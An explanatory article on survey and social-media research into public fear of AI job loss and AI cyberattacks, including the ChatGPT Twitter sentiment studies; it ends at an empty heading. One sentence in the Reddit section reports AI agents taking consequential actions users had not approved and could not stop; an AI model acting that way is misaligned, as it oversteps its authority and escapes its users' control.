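# Public fears of AI job loss and AI cyberattacks, and whether they fade as people learn what the systems can do

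## The question and how public fear is measured

In opinion research, people often say they worry that artificial intelligence (AI) will take people's jobs and that criminals or hostile states will use it to break into computers and steal data. Both worries became everyday subjects after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes text on request, on 30 November 2022. Pollsters, economists and computer scientists have since tried to measure how many people hold these fears, how strongly, and whether the fears change.

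People often expect fear to peak when a new tool appears and to ease as the public learns what it can and cannot do. Koonchanok, Pan and Jang (2023), in *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter*, found that posts about jobs and cybersecurity were mostly negative and suggested that attitudes might shift once people better understood the chatbot's abilities. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025), a study of Latin American opinion, cites British and German research in which concern rises after media and policy events and weakens with familiarity. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) formally hypothesizes that Americans with more experience of ChatGPT will report less concern.

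The idea is plausible, but it leaves open how people learn, what they discover, and which of several quite different things counts as fear.

### The familiarity hypothesis

The familiarity hypothesis is the general claim that people become more favourable to a technology as they learn about it or use it. Researchers argued over it in the 2000s in connection with nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Polls had found that few Americans knew much about nanotechnology, but most of those who did liked it. Some researchers inferred that everyone else would come to like it too.

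*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) tested that inference on about 1,850 Americans. Roughly 1,500 read only a short neutral description of nanotechnology, while the other 350 also read a paragraph on its benefits and another on its risks. The larger group showed the familiar pattern, with 81% of those who already knew something about nanotechnology thinking its benefits outweighed its risks, against 47% of the rest. But the knowledgeable people were also less worried about private gun ownership, mad cow disease and nuclear power, and it is hard to believe that reading about nanotechnology caused this. More likely, a shared outlook made them both relaxed about risk and curious about new science.

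The extra paragraphs did not shift the average either. On a four-point scale where higher numbers meant more benefit, the average was 2.66 without the information and 2.65 with it. But people with individualistic values scored 0.11 higher if they had read the information, and people with communitarian values scored 0.16 lower. The published version of the study, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, notes that some researchers had never endorsed the hypothesis, because learning more about a new science could also create anxiety.

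People learn little from reading two paragraphs about nanotechnology, which is hardly comparable to months of using a chatbot. The self-selection problem still applies to AI, because people who started using ChatGPT early probably differ from those who avoid it.

A second complication is that liking a technology and fearing it can rise together, so a study that finds users more favourable to AI doesn't show that they fear it less. In *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (2026), respondents who were more familiar with AI were more likely to call its use in medical decisions helpful and fair, but also risky. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 American adults, found a similar pattern. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 12% were very excited about it and 50% very concerned. Among those who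 said they knew hardly anything, the figures were 3% and 31%. The first group is small, perhaps 200 people, so its percentages are imprecise.

### Three ways of learning what AI can do

People can learn about an AI tool by using it, by being told about it, or by seeing what happens to jobs and computer systems after its release. The idea that fear fades as people learn does not distinguish between these ways of learning, though any of them could raise or lower fear.

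*Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, a survey of just over 1,500 American workers by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank, suggests that using AI may work as a kind of exposure therapy because it shows workers the tool's limits, and that it may also show them how AI complements what they do. In contrast, Makridis writes in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, an article for the polling firm Gallup, that when a tool speeds up a task, the worker may start to wonder whether anyone still needs them. People who rarely use AI seldom face that question. EIG found users less worried than non-users, while Gallup found frequent users more worried than occasional ones. Both could be right, because they compare different groups.

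People are told what AI can do through news stories, forecasts, demonstrations and explanations. An account of a chatbot's mistakes might calm a reader who had thought it more capable, while a forecast that machines will soon do clerical work might alarm someone who had not thought about it. Information may also leave people's fears unchanged. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which people read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the dates barely affected their worry.

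Learning from results takes longest. Fear of mass layoffs should weaken if years go by without them, and grow if large employers cite AI when they cut staff, as Amazon, Microsoft and others have done since 2025. Similarly, fear of AI cyberattacks should weaken if a predicted wave of AI-written attacks doesn't arrive, and grow if investigators trace a serious break-in to an AI system. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, argue that American workers have so far learned from using AI, not from seeing its results. They found no statistically significant change in job postings or layoffs in the occupations most exposed to AI, yet workers who used AI for more hours a week were more afraid of losing their jobs to it.

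Learning what AI can do will calm people only if they expected something worse than what they find. That depends on the technology as well as on people's expectations, and the technology keeps changing. Someone who worked out in 2023 what ChatGPT could do had to start again with its successors. In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and 8% said more slowly.

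### What surveys measure

Pollsters ask about two kinds of fear over AI and jobs, and the results are very different. Societal job fear is the belief that AI will reduce the overall number of jobs. The American pollster Pew Research Center (2026) measures this by asking whether AI will lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years. Personal job fear is the worry that one's own job will go. Quinnipiac measures this by asking employed people how concerned they are that AI "may make your job obsolete".

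In the same Quinnipiac poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, while 30% of employed adults were very or somewhat concerned about their own job. EIG found that 42% of workers called AI a threat to jobs and 24% called it a threat to their own career. These answers can both be reasonable, because if a country lost a tenth of its jobs, nine in ten workers would keep theirs, and neither poll asked how large the loss would be. But a writer could cite either figure as "fear of AI job loss", and the one for jobs in general is about twice the one for people's own jobs.

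Pew also asks more broadly whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The answers help track the general mood, but they cannot show whether jobs, security or something else caused the concern.

Surveys can also ask for answers in words or in numbers. Dominitz and Manski (1996), in *Perceptions of Economic Insecurity*, objected to questions that offer answers such as "very likely" or "fairly likely". Different people mean different things by these phrases, and with only four options, a person's view can change somewhat while their answer stays the same. They instead asked people for the percent chance that they would lose their job in the next 12 months, which is called a subjective job-loss probability. Hartley and colleagues use the same approach for AI, asking workers for the probability, from 0 to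 100%, of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer is 20%.

*Fears and realisations of employment insecurity* compared employees' expectations with what later happened to them and found that numerical scales worked better than verbal ones, although employees on average overestimated their chance of losing their job. One weakness of percentages is that some people answer 50 when they have no idea.

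Averages of such answers are also easy to misread. According to Makridis, about 19% of American workers told Gallup in early 2026 that their job was somewhat or very likely to be eliminated within five years. That figure is a share of workers, whereas the 20% from Hartley and colleagues is an average of probabilities over a shorter period. An average of 20% could come from every worker answering 20%, or from one in five answering 100% and the rest zero.

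Neither kind of question establishes how frightened people are. Psychologists who study work distinguish between thinking a job is at risk and worrying about it, a difference examined in *The cognitive/affective distinction of job insecurity*. Dominitz and Manski point to a similar problem in polls on fear of crime, where the risk people perceive and the emotion they feel may be only weakly related. This seems likely to apply to AI-enabled cyberattacks too. Someone may think their data will almost certainly be stolen and not worry about it, so worry could fade while the perceived danger stayed the same.

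Pollsters can track changes in opinion by questioning a new sample each time, called a repeated cross-section, or by questioning the same people again, called a panel. Quinnipiac University (2026) used new samples and reports that 24% of employed Americans were concerned about their own job in 2023, 21% in 2025 and 30% in 2026. Hillygus and Snell (2015), in *Longitudinal Surveys*, explain that repeated cross-sections are good at tracking the public as a whole, and can do this better than panels because they include newcomers to the population, but they cannot identify who changed their mind. In election campaigns, polls typically find about 5% of voters undecided at any given time, but panels show that these are not always the same voters. Likewise, the overall level of fear about AI could stay steady while some people become less afraid and others become more afraid.

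Panels lose members over time, and repeated questioning might alter people's answers, although Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (2021) found that this added no significant error to Pew's own estimates. Surveys described as using a "panel" do not always report how individuals' answers change. Pew's American Trends Panel is a standing pool of people who answer its surveys, but the AI figures Pew publishes from it are totals for each date. Gallup, by contrast, has used its pool to follow the same workers' job fears between 2023 and 2026.

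Both designs require the question to stay the same. Pew's 2021 question about excitement and concern referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and came with a short explanation of them. Later versions did neither, so comparisons that start in 2021 need a little caution.

### How researchers read social media posts

Social media posts have an advantage over polls because people write them from the first days after a release, without waiting for a pollster to ask. Turning the posts into a measure of opinion takes several steps.

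Researchers start with a search term, such as the hashtag #ChatGPT, and collect the posts that contain it. If a translator complains that machines have taken her clients but leaves out the hashtag, the search misses her post.

Next they remove repeated posts, advertisements and bots (automated accounts). There is no sure way to recognise a bot from its posts. Koonchanok and colleagues treated the most active 1% of users as bots, a rule that could easily misclassify some people who post often and miss some bots that post rarely.

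Software then labels the sentiment, or tone, of each remaining post as positive, neutral or negative. Older programs look words up in a list of emotional scores, adjust for things like negation and emojis, and convert the total into a label. Newer ones are language models trained on millions of posts and then on examples labeled by people. To check a program, researchers label a sample of posts by hand and calculate the program's recall, the share of posts of each tone that it correctly finds, averaged over the three tones. When Koonchanok and colleagues did this with 1,000 tweets, a word-list program scored about 51% and the best language model about 68%. Random guessing would score 33%. The best model also found too few negative posts. If that error stayed constant, it would distort the level of negativity more than its trend, but it may change as people discuss new subjects.

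The last step is to sort posts by subject. Topic modelling does this without a predefined list of subjects. *BERTopic* (Grootendorst, 2022) describes a method in which a language model first turns each post into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm then groups similar posts into clusters. A formula picks out the words that are common in one cluster and uncommon in the others, which the researcher can use to name the cluster "jobs" or "education". Many posts may not fit any cluster, as with almost half the tweets in the Koonchanok study. After sorting the posts, researchers can track the share of negative posts in the jobs cluster over time.

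That share describes texts, so it is only an indirect measure of what their writers fear. Tone also differs from stance, which is whether a text is for, against or neutral towards a named thing. *Stance Detection* (2023) gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which is cheerful in tone but opposes Trump. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) gives a tweet that opposes legal abortion in a positive tone. Stance towards ChatGPT would be closer to an attitude than tone is, but a person can favour ChatGPT and still expect it to destroy jobs. The mix of people posting may also change. If worried users stop posting, the average tone improves even though nobody has changed their mind (a composition effect).

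### One person, several results

Suppose Nora keeps the accounts for a chain of garden centres. She enjoys ChatGPT and posts, with the hashtag, that it is amazing and has just done her month-end report in four minutes. She expects programs like it to leave much less work for bookkeepers, but she thinks her own job is safe because the owner trusts her and dislikes change.

| Measure | Nora's result |
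|---|---|
| Tone of her post | Positive |
| Stance towards ChatGPT | In favour |
| Topic of her post | Office work or accounting, probably not jobs |
| Societal job fear | Expects fewer jobs |
| Personal job fear | "Not so concerned" |
| Subjective job-loss probability, two years | 5% |

Depending on the measure, Nora is an enthusiast, a pessimist or a worker with nothing to worry about, and all of these are accurate. Suppose that a year later a rival chain replaces half its accounts staff with software, and Nora raises her estimate of her own risk from 5% to 15%. She still ticks "not so concerned" and still expects fewer jobs, and she has stopped posting about ChatGPT because the novelty has worn off. Only the percentage question shows that her estimate of the danger has risen.

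### What real fading would look like

Good evidence that fear fades would come from asking the same people the same question before and after they learn something definite about AI. The question would ask about a specific fear, such as the chance of losing their own job within two years, and the researchers would record whether people had used an AI tool, read about it or watched its effects.

They would also need a comparison group that had not had the same experience, because opinions also change with the news and the economy. Ideally, they would assign people to the groups at random, since people who seek out a new technology tend to differ from others already. Braman and colleagues compared separate groups for the further reason that people who answer a question, read some information and then answer again may change their answer simply to appear open-minded. Asking everyone again some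 months later would show whether any drop in fear had lasted.

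## ChatGPT on Twitter: jobs and cybersecurity stayed negative

Koonchanok and colleagues tracked how people wrote about ChatGPT on Twitter over its first six months. They started with 462,980 tweets containing the hashtag #ChatGPT, posted between 5 December 2022 and 10 June 2023, from a public collection on Kaggle, a dataset-sharing website. After cleaning the data, they had 314,645 tweets. They labelled the tone of each remaining tweet using XLM-T, a language model trained on 198 million tweets.

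Over the whole period, 35.28% of the tweets were positive, 45.79% neutral and 18.92% negative. (The paper's discussion gives the negative share as 8.92%, which must be a misprint, because the three figures would add to only 90%.) The negative share fell from 21.75% at the start to 13.94% at the end. The last month of data covers only ten days, so the final figure is slightly uncertain. Still, a fall of that size is about what the familiarity hypothesis would predict.

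### Jobs and cybersecurity as exceptions

Splitting the tweets by subject changes the results. Koonchanok and colleagues grouped them with BERTopic and compared the first 12 weeks (roughly December to February) with weeks 13 to 25 (roughly March to May).

| Topic | Positive tweets | Negative tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Education, Healthcare, Art, Prompt Engineering (how to word requests to a chatbot) | Rose | Fell |
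| Marketing, Writing | Nearly constant | Fell |
| Jobs, Cybersecurity | Little change | Little change |
| Lawyers | Fell | Rose |

Jobs and Cybersecurity were the only topics with a mainly negative tone in the first 12 weeks. The general tone improved afterwards, but it barely changed on these two subjects, which are the ones people are supposed to become calmer about.

Koonchanok and colleagues think the negativity may have come from anxiety about disruption. They suggest that attitudes "might shift" with better understanding, but this is conjecture, because they did not measure what people understood. Sentiment about jobs and cybersecurity stayed negative over the six months, though that may have been too short a time to see a shift.

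The chatbot also changed during those months. OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, to paying ChatGPT users on 14 March 2023, early in the second period. A copywriter who decided in February that the chatbot was no threat had reason to check again in March. If the old model's mistakes reassured some people while the new model's abilities alarmed others, the average tone could have stayed the same.

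Tweets in the Lawyers topic became more negative. Koonchanok and colleagues suggest this reflects hesitation about trusting ChatGPT with legal work, and they cite research in which it performed below the level of law school graduates. If they are right, these people liked the tool less because of something they had learned about it. But a lawyer who finds that ChatGPT writes poor briefs has less reason to fear for her job, so her tweets could become more negative while her fear declined.

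The jobs topic was also fairly small. In an earlier version of the study, which ended in March 2023 and covered 174,840 tweets after cleaning, the "Job Replacement" topic contained 2,761 tweets, or 1.6%. The researchers scored each tweet by multiplying its sentiment label (−1, 0 or 1) by the probability the model gave to that label. A tweet complaining that ChatGPT had become annoying and less interesting scored −0.934, while a more speculative one about the value of meeting in person scored −0.570. Job Replacement was the only one of the 15 largest topics with an average score below zero, and it was only slightly below.

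Koonchanok and colleagues looked for occupations in users' profiles and found one for about 60% of the tweets. Cybersecurity was the most common topic among people in computing and mathematics. This doesn't prove that they wrote the negative tweets, but it makes it harder to attribute the topic's negative tone to people outside the field who misunderstood the technology. Jobs was not among the five most common topics in any occupational group, including writers and artists.

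### What labelling errors do to a trend

XLM-T was the best program the researchers tested, but its average recall was only 67.6%, and it missed too many negative tweets. Even if such errors stay constant over time, they make changes look smaller than they are.

Suppose a program catches a share r of the truly negative tweets and wrongly labels a share f of the others as negative. If the true negative share is p, the program reports:

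reported share = r × p + f × (1 − p)

The study gives only the average recall, so the values here are invented. If the program labels 60% of negative tweets as negative (r) and mislabels 5% of the others as negative (f), it would report a true negative share of 30% as 21.5% and a true share of 16% as 13.8%. A real fall of 14 points would therefore look like a fall of less than 8. The program multiplies every change by r − f, which is 0.55 in this example. At that rate, the true change in Jobs and Cybersecurity could be nearly twice the "minimal" one measured, though still fairly small.

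The errors may also differ between topics. A security engineer who calmly explains how ChatGPT could help detect malware has to use words that mostly appear in bad news, so a program may classify her tweet as negative. With tweets about jobs, a program can make the opposite error and miss the writer's fear. Koonchanok and colleagues quote a tweet asking "Will your Job be replaced by upcoming GPT-4 and ChatGPT?" as an example of generic discussion. Its tone is neutral, but the writer may have been quite worried.

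The comparison between topics covers only about 161,000 tweets, because 48.89% of the total fitted no topic. The excluded tweets could include many worries about work that were phrased too unusually to join a cluster. Other tweets about job loss may have been assigned to a different topic. For example, a tweet from an illustrator who says she has lost a client to a machine might well be assigned to Art. The Jobs topic probably captures talk about work in general better than it captures people's fears for their own jobs.

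### Promotion and falling shares

Hashtags help strangers find a post, so they are useful to anyone with something to sell. Promotional posts can lower the percentage of tweets that are negative even if the number of negative tweets stays the same. Suppose 100 of 460 tweets are negative, or 21.7%. If a few months later there are again 100 negative tweets, plus 257 additional posts offering prompt collections and online courses, the negative share falls to 100 of 717, or 13.9%. This is almost exactly the fall in the real data.

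Many of the tweets were promotional. Ng and Chow (2024), in *Powerful tool or too powerful?*, examined 4.25 million English tweets from ChatGPT's first three months and looked closely at six peaks in the discussion. During one peak, technology accounts and bots promoted guides, crash courses and tutorials. The emoji of a hand pointing down, which usually directs readers to a link or further posts, was among the five most common emojis in each of the 13 weeks. Koonchanok and colleagues used keywords to filter out cryptocurrency advertisements, yet Crypto was still the most common topic among users in business and finance.

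None of this shows that promotion grew, and the size of the collection gives some reason to doubt that dilution explains the whole fall. By 17 March 2023 the collection held 274,581 tweets, or about 2,700 a day before cleaning. The remaining 188,000 or so arrived at about 2,200 a day. Because the daily total did not grow as it does in the example, the number of negative tweets probably fell along with their share.

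That inference assumes the collection included a similar share of the tweets about ChatGPT throughout, which is hard to check because the share was always small. *ChatGPT in education* counted 16.8 million tweets containing the word "ChatGPT" in the first two months, rising from just over 100,000 a day in early December to more than half a million a day by the end of January. The hashtag collection for all six months contains less than 3% as many tweets.

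### People who stop posting

Even a real fall in complaints need not mean that anyone felt reassured, because the study did not follow a panel of users.

If 1,000 people posted in January about their fear of losing their jobs to ChatGPT, and by April 800 of them had stopped worrying and stopped posting, the Jobs topic would look just as negative as before, because the remaining 200 would be as worried as ever. So the steady negativity in Jobs and Cybersecurity doesn't support the idea that fear fades, but it doesn't rule it out either. Counting job tweets over time would help a little, but it wouldn't distinguish people who felt better from people who got bored or worried people who left Twitter.

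Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, treat 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT as evidence of what users find worth posting about. Posts about programming with ChatGPT became less common, probably because it had become routine or because programmers had moved to more specialised forums, not because people had stopped doing it. People may likewise stop mentioning a fear once it is no longer new, even if they still feel it.

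A change in what people tweet about can also shift the average tone. Leiter, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT*, found that Japanese tweets about the chatbot became more positive during its first ten weeks. Over the same weeks, users wrote more in Japanese about business and technology and less about news and social concerns, the subjects with the highest share of negative tweets. This composition effect could account for some or all of the improvement. A similar shift may explain part of the overall fall in negative tweets in the hashtag data, but it can't explain all of it, because negative tweets also became less common within Education, Healthcare and several other topics.

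### Whether fear was strongest at the start

Haque, Dharmadasa and colleagues (2022), in *I think this is the most disruptive technology*, collected 10,732 English tweets from 5 to 7 December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, when fear should be highest if it fades after a tool appears. They sorted the tweets into nine topics and labelled 100 from each by hand because software mislabelled too many. The largest topic was "Future Careers & Opportunities". Of its 100 labelled tweets, 75 were positive, 9 were neutral and 16 were negative. The negative tweets expressed fear of losing jobs to ChatGPT. Of the labelled tweets about the chatbot's intelligence, 20% were negative, and the worries included hacking, terrorism and unemployment.

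This is nearly the reverse of what Koonchanok and colleagues found for Jobs, though both datasets start on the same day. The topics are probably too different to compare directly. A prediction that tiny teams will soon build hugely valuable companies counts towards future careers but might not fall in a cluster about replacing workers. With only 100 tweets, the 16% is also uncertain by about seven points either way. Even so, there is little sign of an initial wave of fear in these tweets, and most early users who wrote about the future of work seem to have been enjoying themselves.

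Leiter and colleagues collected 334,808 tweets in 61 languages, from the day of ChatGPT's release to 9 February 2023, and labelled their sentiment with a model from the same family as XLM-T. Overall, 17.9% were negative, and that share stayed stable from week to week, so negativity didn't peak and then decline in the following weeks either. Positive tweets became less common and neutral ones more common, which Leiter and colleagues read as a more rational view setting in after the initial hype.

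They also read some of the tweets themselves. Of 20 negative tweets from January, 13 expressed frustration with the chatbot, for instance over false information, and only a minority of the 20 concerned job loss. A fall in the negative share could therefore partly mean that fewer people were annoyed by wrong answers. Of 20 tweets that another program had labelled as fearful, 9 called ChatGPT scary because it was so capable, and 8 raised specific concerns such as misinformation, job loss or unethical use. Seven of those 8 came after the second or third update, not at ChatGPT's release. Eight tweets are far too few to establish a pattern, but they do not suggest that specific fears came first and then wore off.

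In the hand checks, 9 of 40 tweets had wrong labels, mostly because another sentiment was confused with neutral. Leiter and colleagues hoped that such errors would cancel out in the totals. But Koonchanok and colleagues found that a very similar model undercounted negative tweets, which suggests that the errors do not cancel out completely.

Heaton, Clos and colleagues (2024), in *The ChatGPT bot is causing panic now*, examined 88,058 tweets to see whether the panic described in the press had reached Twitter, and concluded that it mostly had not. The overall tone was positive from November to March, though it dipped around the launch of ChatGPT Plus, a $20-a-month subscription, on 1 February 2023. The dip might have had more to do with the price or with outages than with fear of AI.

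### Worries in the spring of 2023

*ChatGPT in the public eye* (Cohen, Khavkin and colleagues, 2024) is a second source for the later months. It analysed 178,416 English tweets from 13 February to 4 June 2023, using a different sentiment model and a different method of finding topics. In a topic called "Concerns", 52.28% of tweets were negative and 11.40% were positive. In "Ethics", 42.10% were negative and 9.53% were positive. The average tone of both topics stayed below zero for nearly the whole period, while the other topics stayed positive.

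This broadly agrees with Koonchanok and colleagues, since critical discussion stayed negative while the rest stayed positive. But the search had required words such as "great", "fake" or "dangerous" alongside the chatbot's name, so it favoured people with strong opinions. "Concerns" also covered a lot besides jobs and security, including invented citations and bland writing, and a topic made up of concerns was almost bound to be negative. On security, Koonchanok and colleagues note that their result matches earlier work by Okey and colleagues, who also found that most tweets expressed worry.

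The negative tone was interrupted only once, between 15 and 20 May 2023, when the average tone rose in every topic and even Concerns and Ethics briefly became positive. Cohen and colleagues link this to the launch of Google's chatbot Bard, because many users were tweeting that ChatGPT gave better answers. This change has no obvious connection to whether anyone felt safer, since a worker who feared being replaced by ChatGPT would find little comfort in learning that it was the best chatbot available.

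### How far the tweets still apply

All these tweets date from 2022 and 2023, and their writers were reacting to a program that answered questions in a chat window. Researchers lost easy access to Twitter's data just as companies were starting to build the chatbot into other products. Later evidence from social media comes mostly from Reddit, whose users are disproportionately young, male and educated.

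Dai and colleagues found that ChatGPT became ordinary on Twitter. Among posts asking for help, the share asking how to use it fell from 61% in January 2023 to 26% in November 2025, while the share complaining that it wasn't working as expected rose from 17% to 32%. People had learned what to expect of ChatGPT, and if any kind of learning calms fears, this kind should.

Yet *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about harm from AI, finds that anxiety about the privacy and security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, rose rapidly. Posts about employers adopting AI too early also grew steadily. The researchers picked out these subjects because they were growing faster than the rest, so their growth does not show that fear rose overall. Most of the posts about agents came from people whose agent had done something consequential that they had not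 approved and could not stop in time. These users were worried by what they had seen the system do, an experience no one tweeting about ChatGPT in its first winter could have had with it.

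## Who was speaking: the ChatGPT launch with users identified

The average tone of tweets can change because people change their minds or because different people start posting. To tell which happened, researchers need to know something about who is posting. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, collected 3,793,601 tweets that mentioned ChatGPT between its release on 30 November 2022 and 1 February 2023, and tried to identify the country and occupation of the 1,606,270 people who wrote them. They conclude that the debate became more critical mainly because sceptics joined it, not because early users changed their minds. If so, average tone is a poor guide to whether anyone became more or less afraid.

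### Stance, country and occupation

The researchers first tried standard sentiment programs, but these did badly against labels assigned by hand, so they used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, to classify each tweet's stance. A tweet counted as positive if it took a favourable view of ChatGPT and its impact, and as negative if it took an unfavourable view or expressed concerns. One researcher checked 500 tweets and agreed with the model on 87% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78 out of a maximum of 1. Three people who labelled an earlier set of 500 tweets also disagreed on some of them, scoring 0.67 on a similar measure.

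Over the nine weeks, 30.6% of the tweets were positive, 51.0% were neutral and the remaining 18% or so were negative.

The study used the same model to identify a country for 715,890 users and an occupation for 493,946 from their profiles. In small samples checked by hand, the country fitted the whole profile 83% of the time, and both checkers thought the occupation was reasonable 85% of the time. Computer programmers wrote the most tweets (14.3%), followed by general and operations managers (11.2%) and graphic designers (8.7%). There were few manual workers, so the study mostly covers people who work at a screen.

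Rauchfleisch and colleagues then looked up each occupation in O*NET, an American database that scores how much writing, programming and mathematics a job requires. The scores in this sample ranged from 0 to about 6.

### Which jobs were more favourable

One statistical model estimated how these skills related to the stance of 878,264 tweets, after allowing for general differences between countries and between occupations. Another estimated how the skills related to how soon people joined the discussion. The table gives the effect of one extra point of required skill, with the models' coefficients in brackets. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the effect as a multiplier. For example, e^0.087 is about 1.09, or 9% higher odds.

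| Skill | Odds of a positive tweet rather than a neutral one | Odds of a negative tweet rather than a neutral one | Rate of joining the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 9% higher (0.087) | 6% lower (−0.060) | No clear difference (0.014) |
| Writing | 10% lower (−0.104) | No clear difference (0.002) | 3% lower (−0.027) |
| Programming | No clear difference (−0.017) | No clear difference (0.009) | 10% higher (0.095) |

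People in jobs that required a lot of writing were less enthusiastic about ChatGPT than others, but no more likely to be negative. The paper's abstract is a little misleading in associating both programming and mathematics with early and positive tweets. Programming skill was associated with tweeting early and mathematical skill with a better opinion of ChatGPT, but neither was associated with both. Statisticians, information security analysts, programmers and web developers were among the first to tweet about it, while writers and editors generally came later.

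These effects are fairly small. Most users' jobs were within about 0.6 points of the average for writing, a difference that changes the odds of a positive tweet by only 6%. Differences between occupations that the three skills did not account for typically changed those odds by almost 30%.

The researchers also used Geert Hofstede's country scores for national culture. Users in more individualistic countries joined earlier and were negative more often. Users in countries less comfortable with uncertainty were positive slightly less often, and acceptance of hierarchy made no clear difference.

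### The children's book

On 10 December 2022, a user tweeted that he had spent a weekend with ChatGPT, the image generator Midjourney and other AI tools, and had published a children's book made with them. The tweet spread widely and drew many negative responses from writers, editors, art directors and other creative workers.

The study's supplement reproduces ten widely shared responses. One person, whose sister had drawn 70 illustrations and a cover for a big publisher for about $3,000, asked what the technology would do to artists who were already underpaid and overworked. Two other responses mentioned paying artists. The rest were mostly complaints about stolen artwork, laziness or bad children's books.

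All ten are hostile, but only the one about the sister clearly expresses fear for people's work. An illustrator who thinks a company stole her drawings may not expect to lose work to its product. Much of the anger was also about pictures, which ChatGPT could not make at the time. Negative stance could therefore rise without any rise in fear of job loss.

### How the average can change when nobody changes their mind

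The book brought many creative workers into the discussion at once, and an influx like that can change the average by itself. Suppose enthusiasts are negative in 10% of their tweets about ChatGPT and sceptics in 40%. If enthusiasts write a share e of all the tweets, then:

negative share = 0.10 × e + 0.40 × (1 − e)

At first, enthusiasts write 80% of the tweets and sceptics 20%, and 16% of all tweets are negative. Later, more sceptics join until each group writes half, and the negative share rises to 25%. The debate looks much more critical, but only because sceptics now write a larger share of the tweets.

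The effect also works in reverse. If each group writes 500 tweets a week, and 250 of the 1,000 are negative, the negative share is 25%. If the sceptics then tire of the subject and write only 125 tweets a week, while the enthusiasts carry on as before, 100 of the 625 tweets are negative, which is 16% again. Someone looking only at the percentages might think that fear had faded, even though the sceptics are as worried as before and are just tweeting less.

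Something like this may have happened with vaccines in Italy. According to *How the Italian Twitter Conversation on Vaccines Changed*, an average of 75% of vaccine tweets before the pandemic discouraged vaccination, compared with 15% in February and March 2020. Many opponents seemed to have gone quiet, and the researchers suspect that confidence in vaccines had not changed. The tweets were also about a different vaccine, one against COVID-19 rather than those against measles, flu and meningitis.

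A change in who was tweeting probably explains only part of the fall in negative tweets under the ChatGPT hashtag. With the rates in the example, the enthusiasts' share of tweets would have to rise from 61% to 87% to produce the fall from about 22% to 14% that Koonchanok and colleagues found. That would be a big change in six months, though a smaller one would be enough if the two groups' rates of negative tweets differed more than in the example.

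### Did the same people change their minds?

Rauchfleisch and colleagues are confident that newcomers made the debate more critical. Their most direct evidence is a model in the supplement covering 312,847 users. They scored each tweet 1 for positive, 0 for neutral and −1 for negative, and averaged each user's scores. A user's average was about 0.001 lower for each day later they joined. Over the 63 days this adds up to 0.06, equivalent to 6 in every 100 users moving one step down, from positive to neutral or from neutral to negative.

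Later entrants were somewhat less positive. But the model does not show how anyone's views changed over time, because each user has a single score for everything they wrote. Someone who loved ChatGPT in December and hated it in January could have a neutral score.

The model also cannot separate the effect of joining late from the effect of tweeting late. Suppose all users felt the same on any given day and cooled towards ChatGPT together, from an average of 0.24 at its release to 0.12 nine weeks later. People who joined on the first day and tweeted steadily would average 0.18, and people who joined on the last day would average 0.12. That difference of 0.06, or about 0.001 a day, matches the real data, even though in this example everybody changed their mind and the mix of speakers had no effect.

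The paper's discussion attributes the more critical tone mainly to late arrivals from jobs that require more writing. But late arrivals were still less positive after the model controlled for writing skill. Nationality doesn't explain the change either. Users in individualistic countries were more negative and joined earlier, so their falling share of newcomers should have made the tone more positive.

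In the supplement, the researchers also replaced the level of each skill with its importance to the job, ran separate models for occupations and countries, and treated stance as a scale. None of these checks compares a person's earlier tweets with their later ones. The data would probably allow it, since users wrote 2.4 tweets each on average and many must have posted in both December and January. Without that comparison, the composition effect is a plausible explanation for the more critical debate, but the study hasn't shown that early users kept their views.

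### Why the two Twitter studies disagree

Rauchfleisch and colleagues saw opinion grow more critical, while Koonchanok and colleagues saw negative tweets decline. Part of the explanation is that the studies overlap for only eight weeks, so people could have become more critical up to the end of January and less so by June. The hashtag data also start five days after ChatGPT's release, so they leave out tweets from some of the first users, who were probably among the most excited. A decline from that early excitement would therefore be harder to see.

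The two searches also found different people. Rauchfleisch and colleagues collected tweets in any language that mentioned ChatGPT by name, with or without a hashtag. Someone selling a course on prompts has more reason to add #ChatGPT than an illustrator responding angrily to a tweet about a children's book. The hashtag study may have missed many of the sceptics whose arrival made the wider debate more critical. The larger study, unlike the hashtag study, describes no filter for bots or advertisements.

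The hashtag study also measured tone, while the larger one measured stance. If angry complaints about outages became rarer while calmly worded worries about ChatGPT's impact became more common, tone would improve as stance became more negative.

The programs also made different mistakes. XLM-T undercounted negative tweets in the hashtag study, while GPT-4o mini did almost as well on negative tweets as on others. But a steady undercount can't reverse a trend, so this is probably not the main reason for the disagreement. Labelling the same tweets for both tone and stance would show how much each difference matters.

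The trends also conflict less than they seem to, because much of the movement in both may have been towards indifference. The evidence on late arrivals is an average, which falls when neutral tweets replace positive ones, even if negative tweets do not increase. This fits the finding by Leiter and colleagues that positive tweets became rarer over almost the same weeks while the negative share held steady. In the hashtag data, negative tweets lost share mostly to neutral ones, which rose from 42.46% to 48.09%, while positive tweets rose only from 35.79% to 37.97%.

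### Illustrators and data scientists

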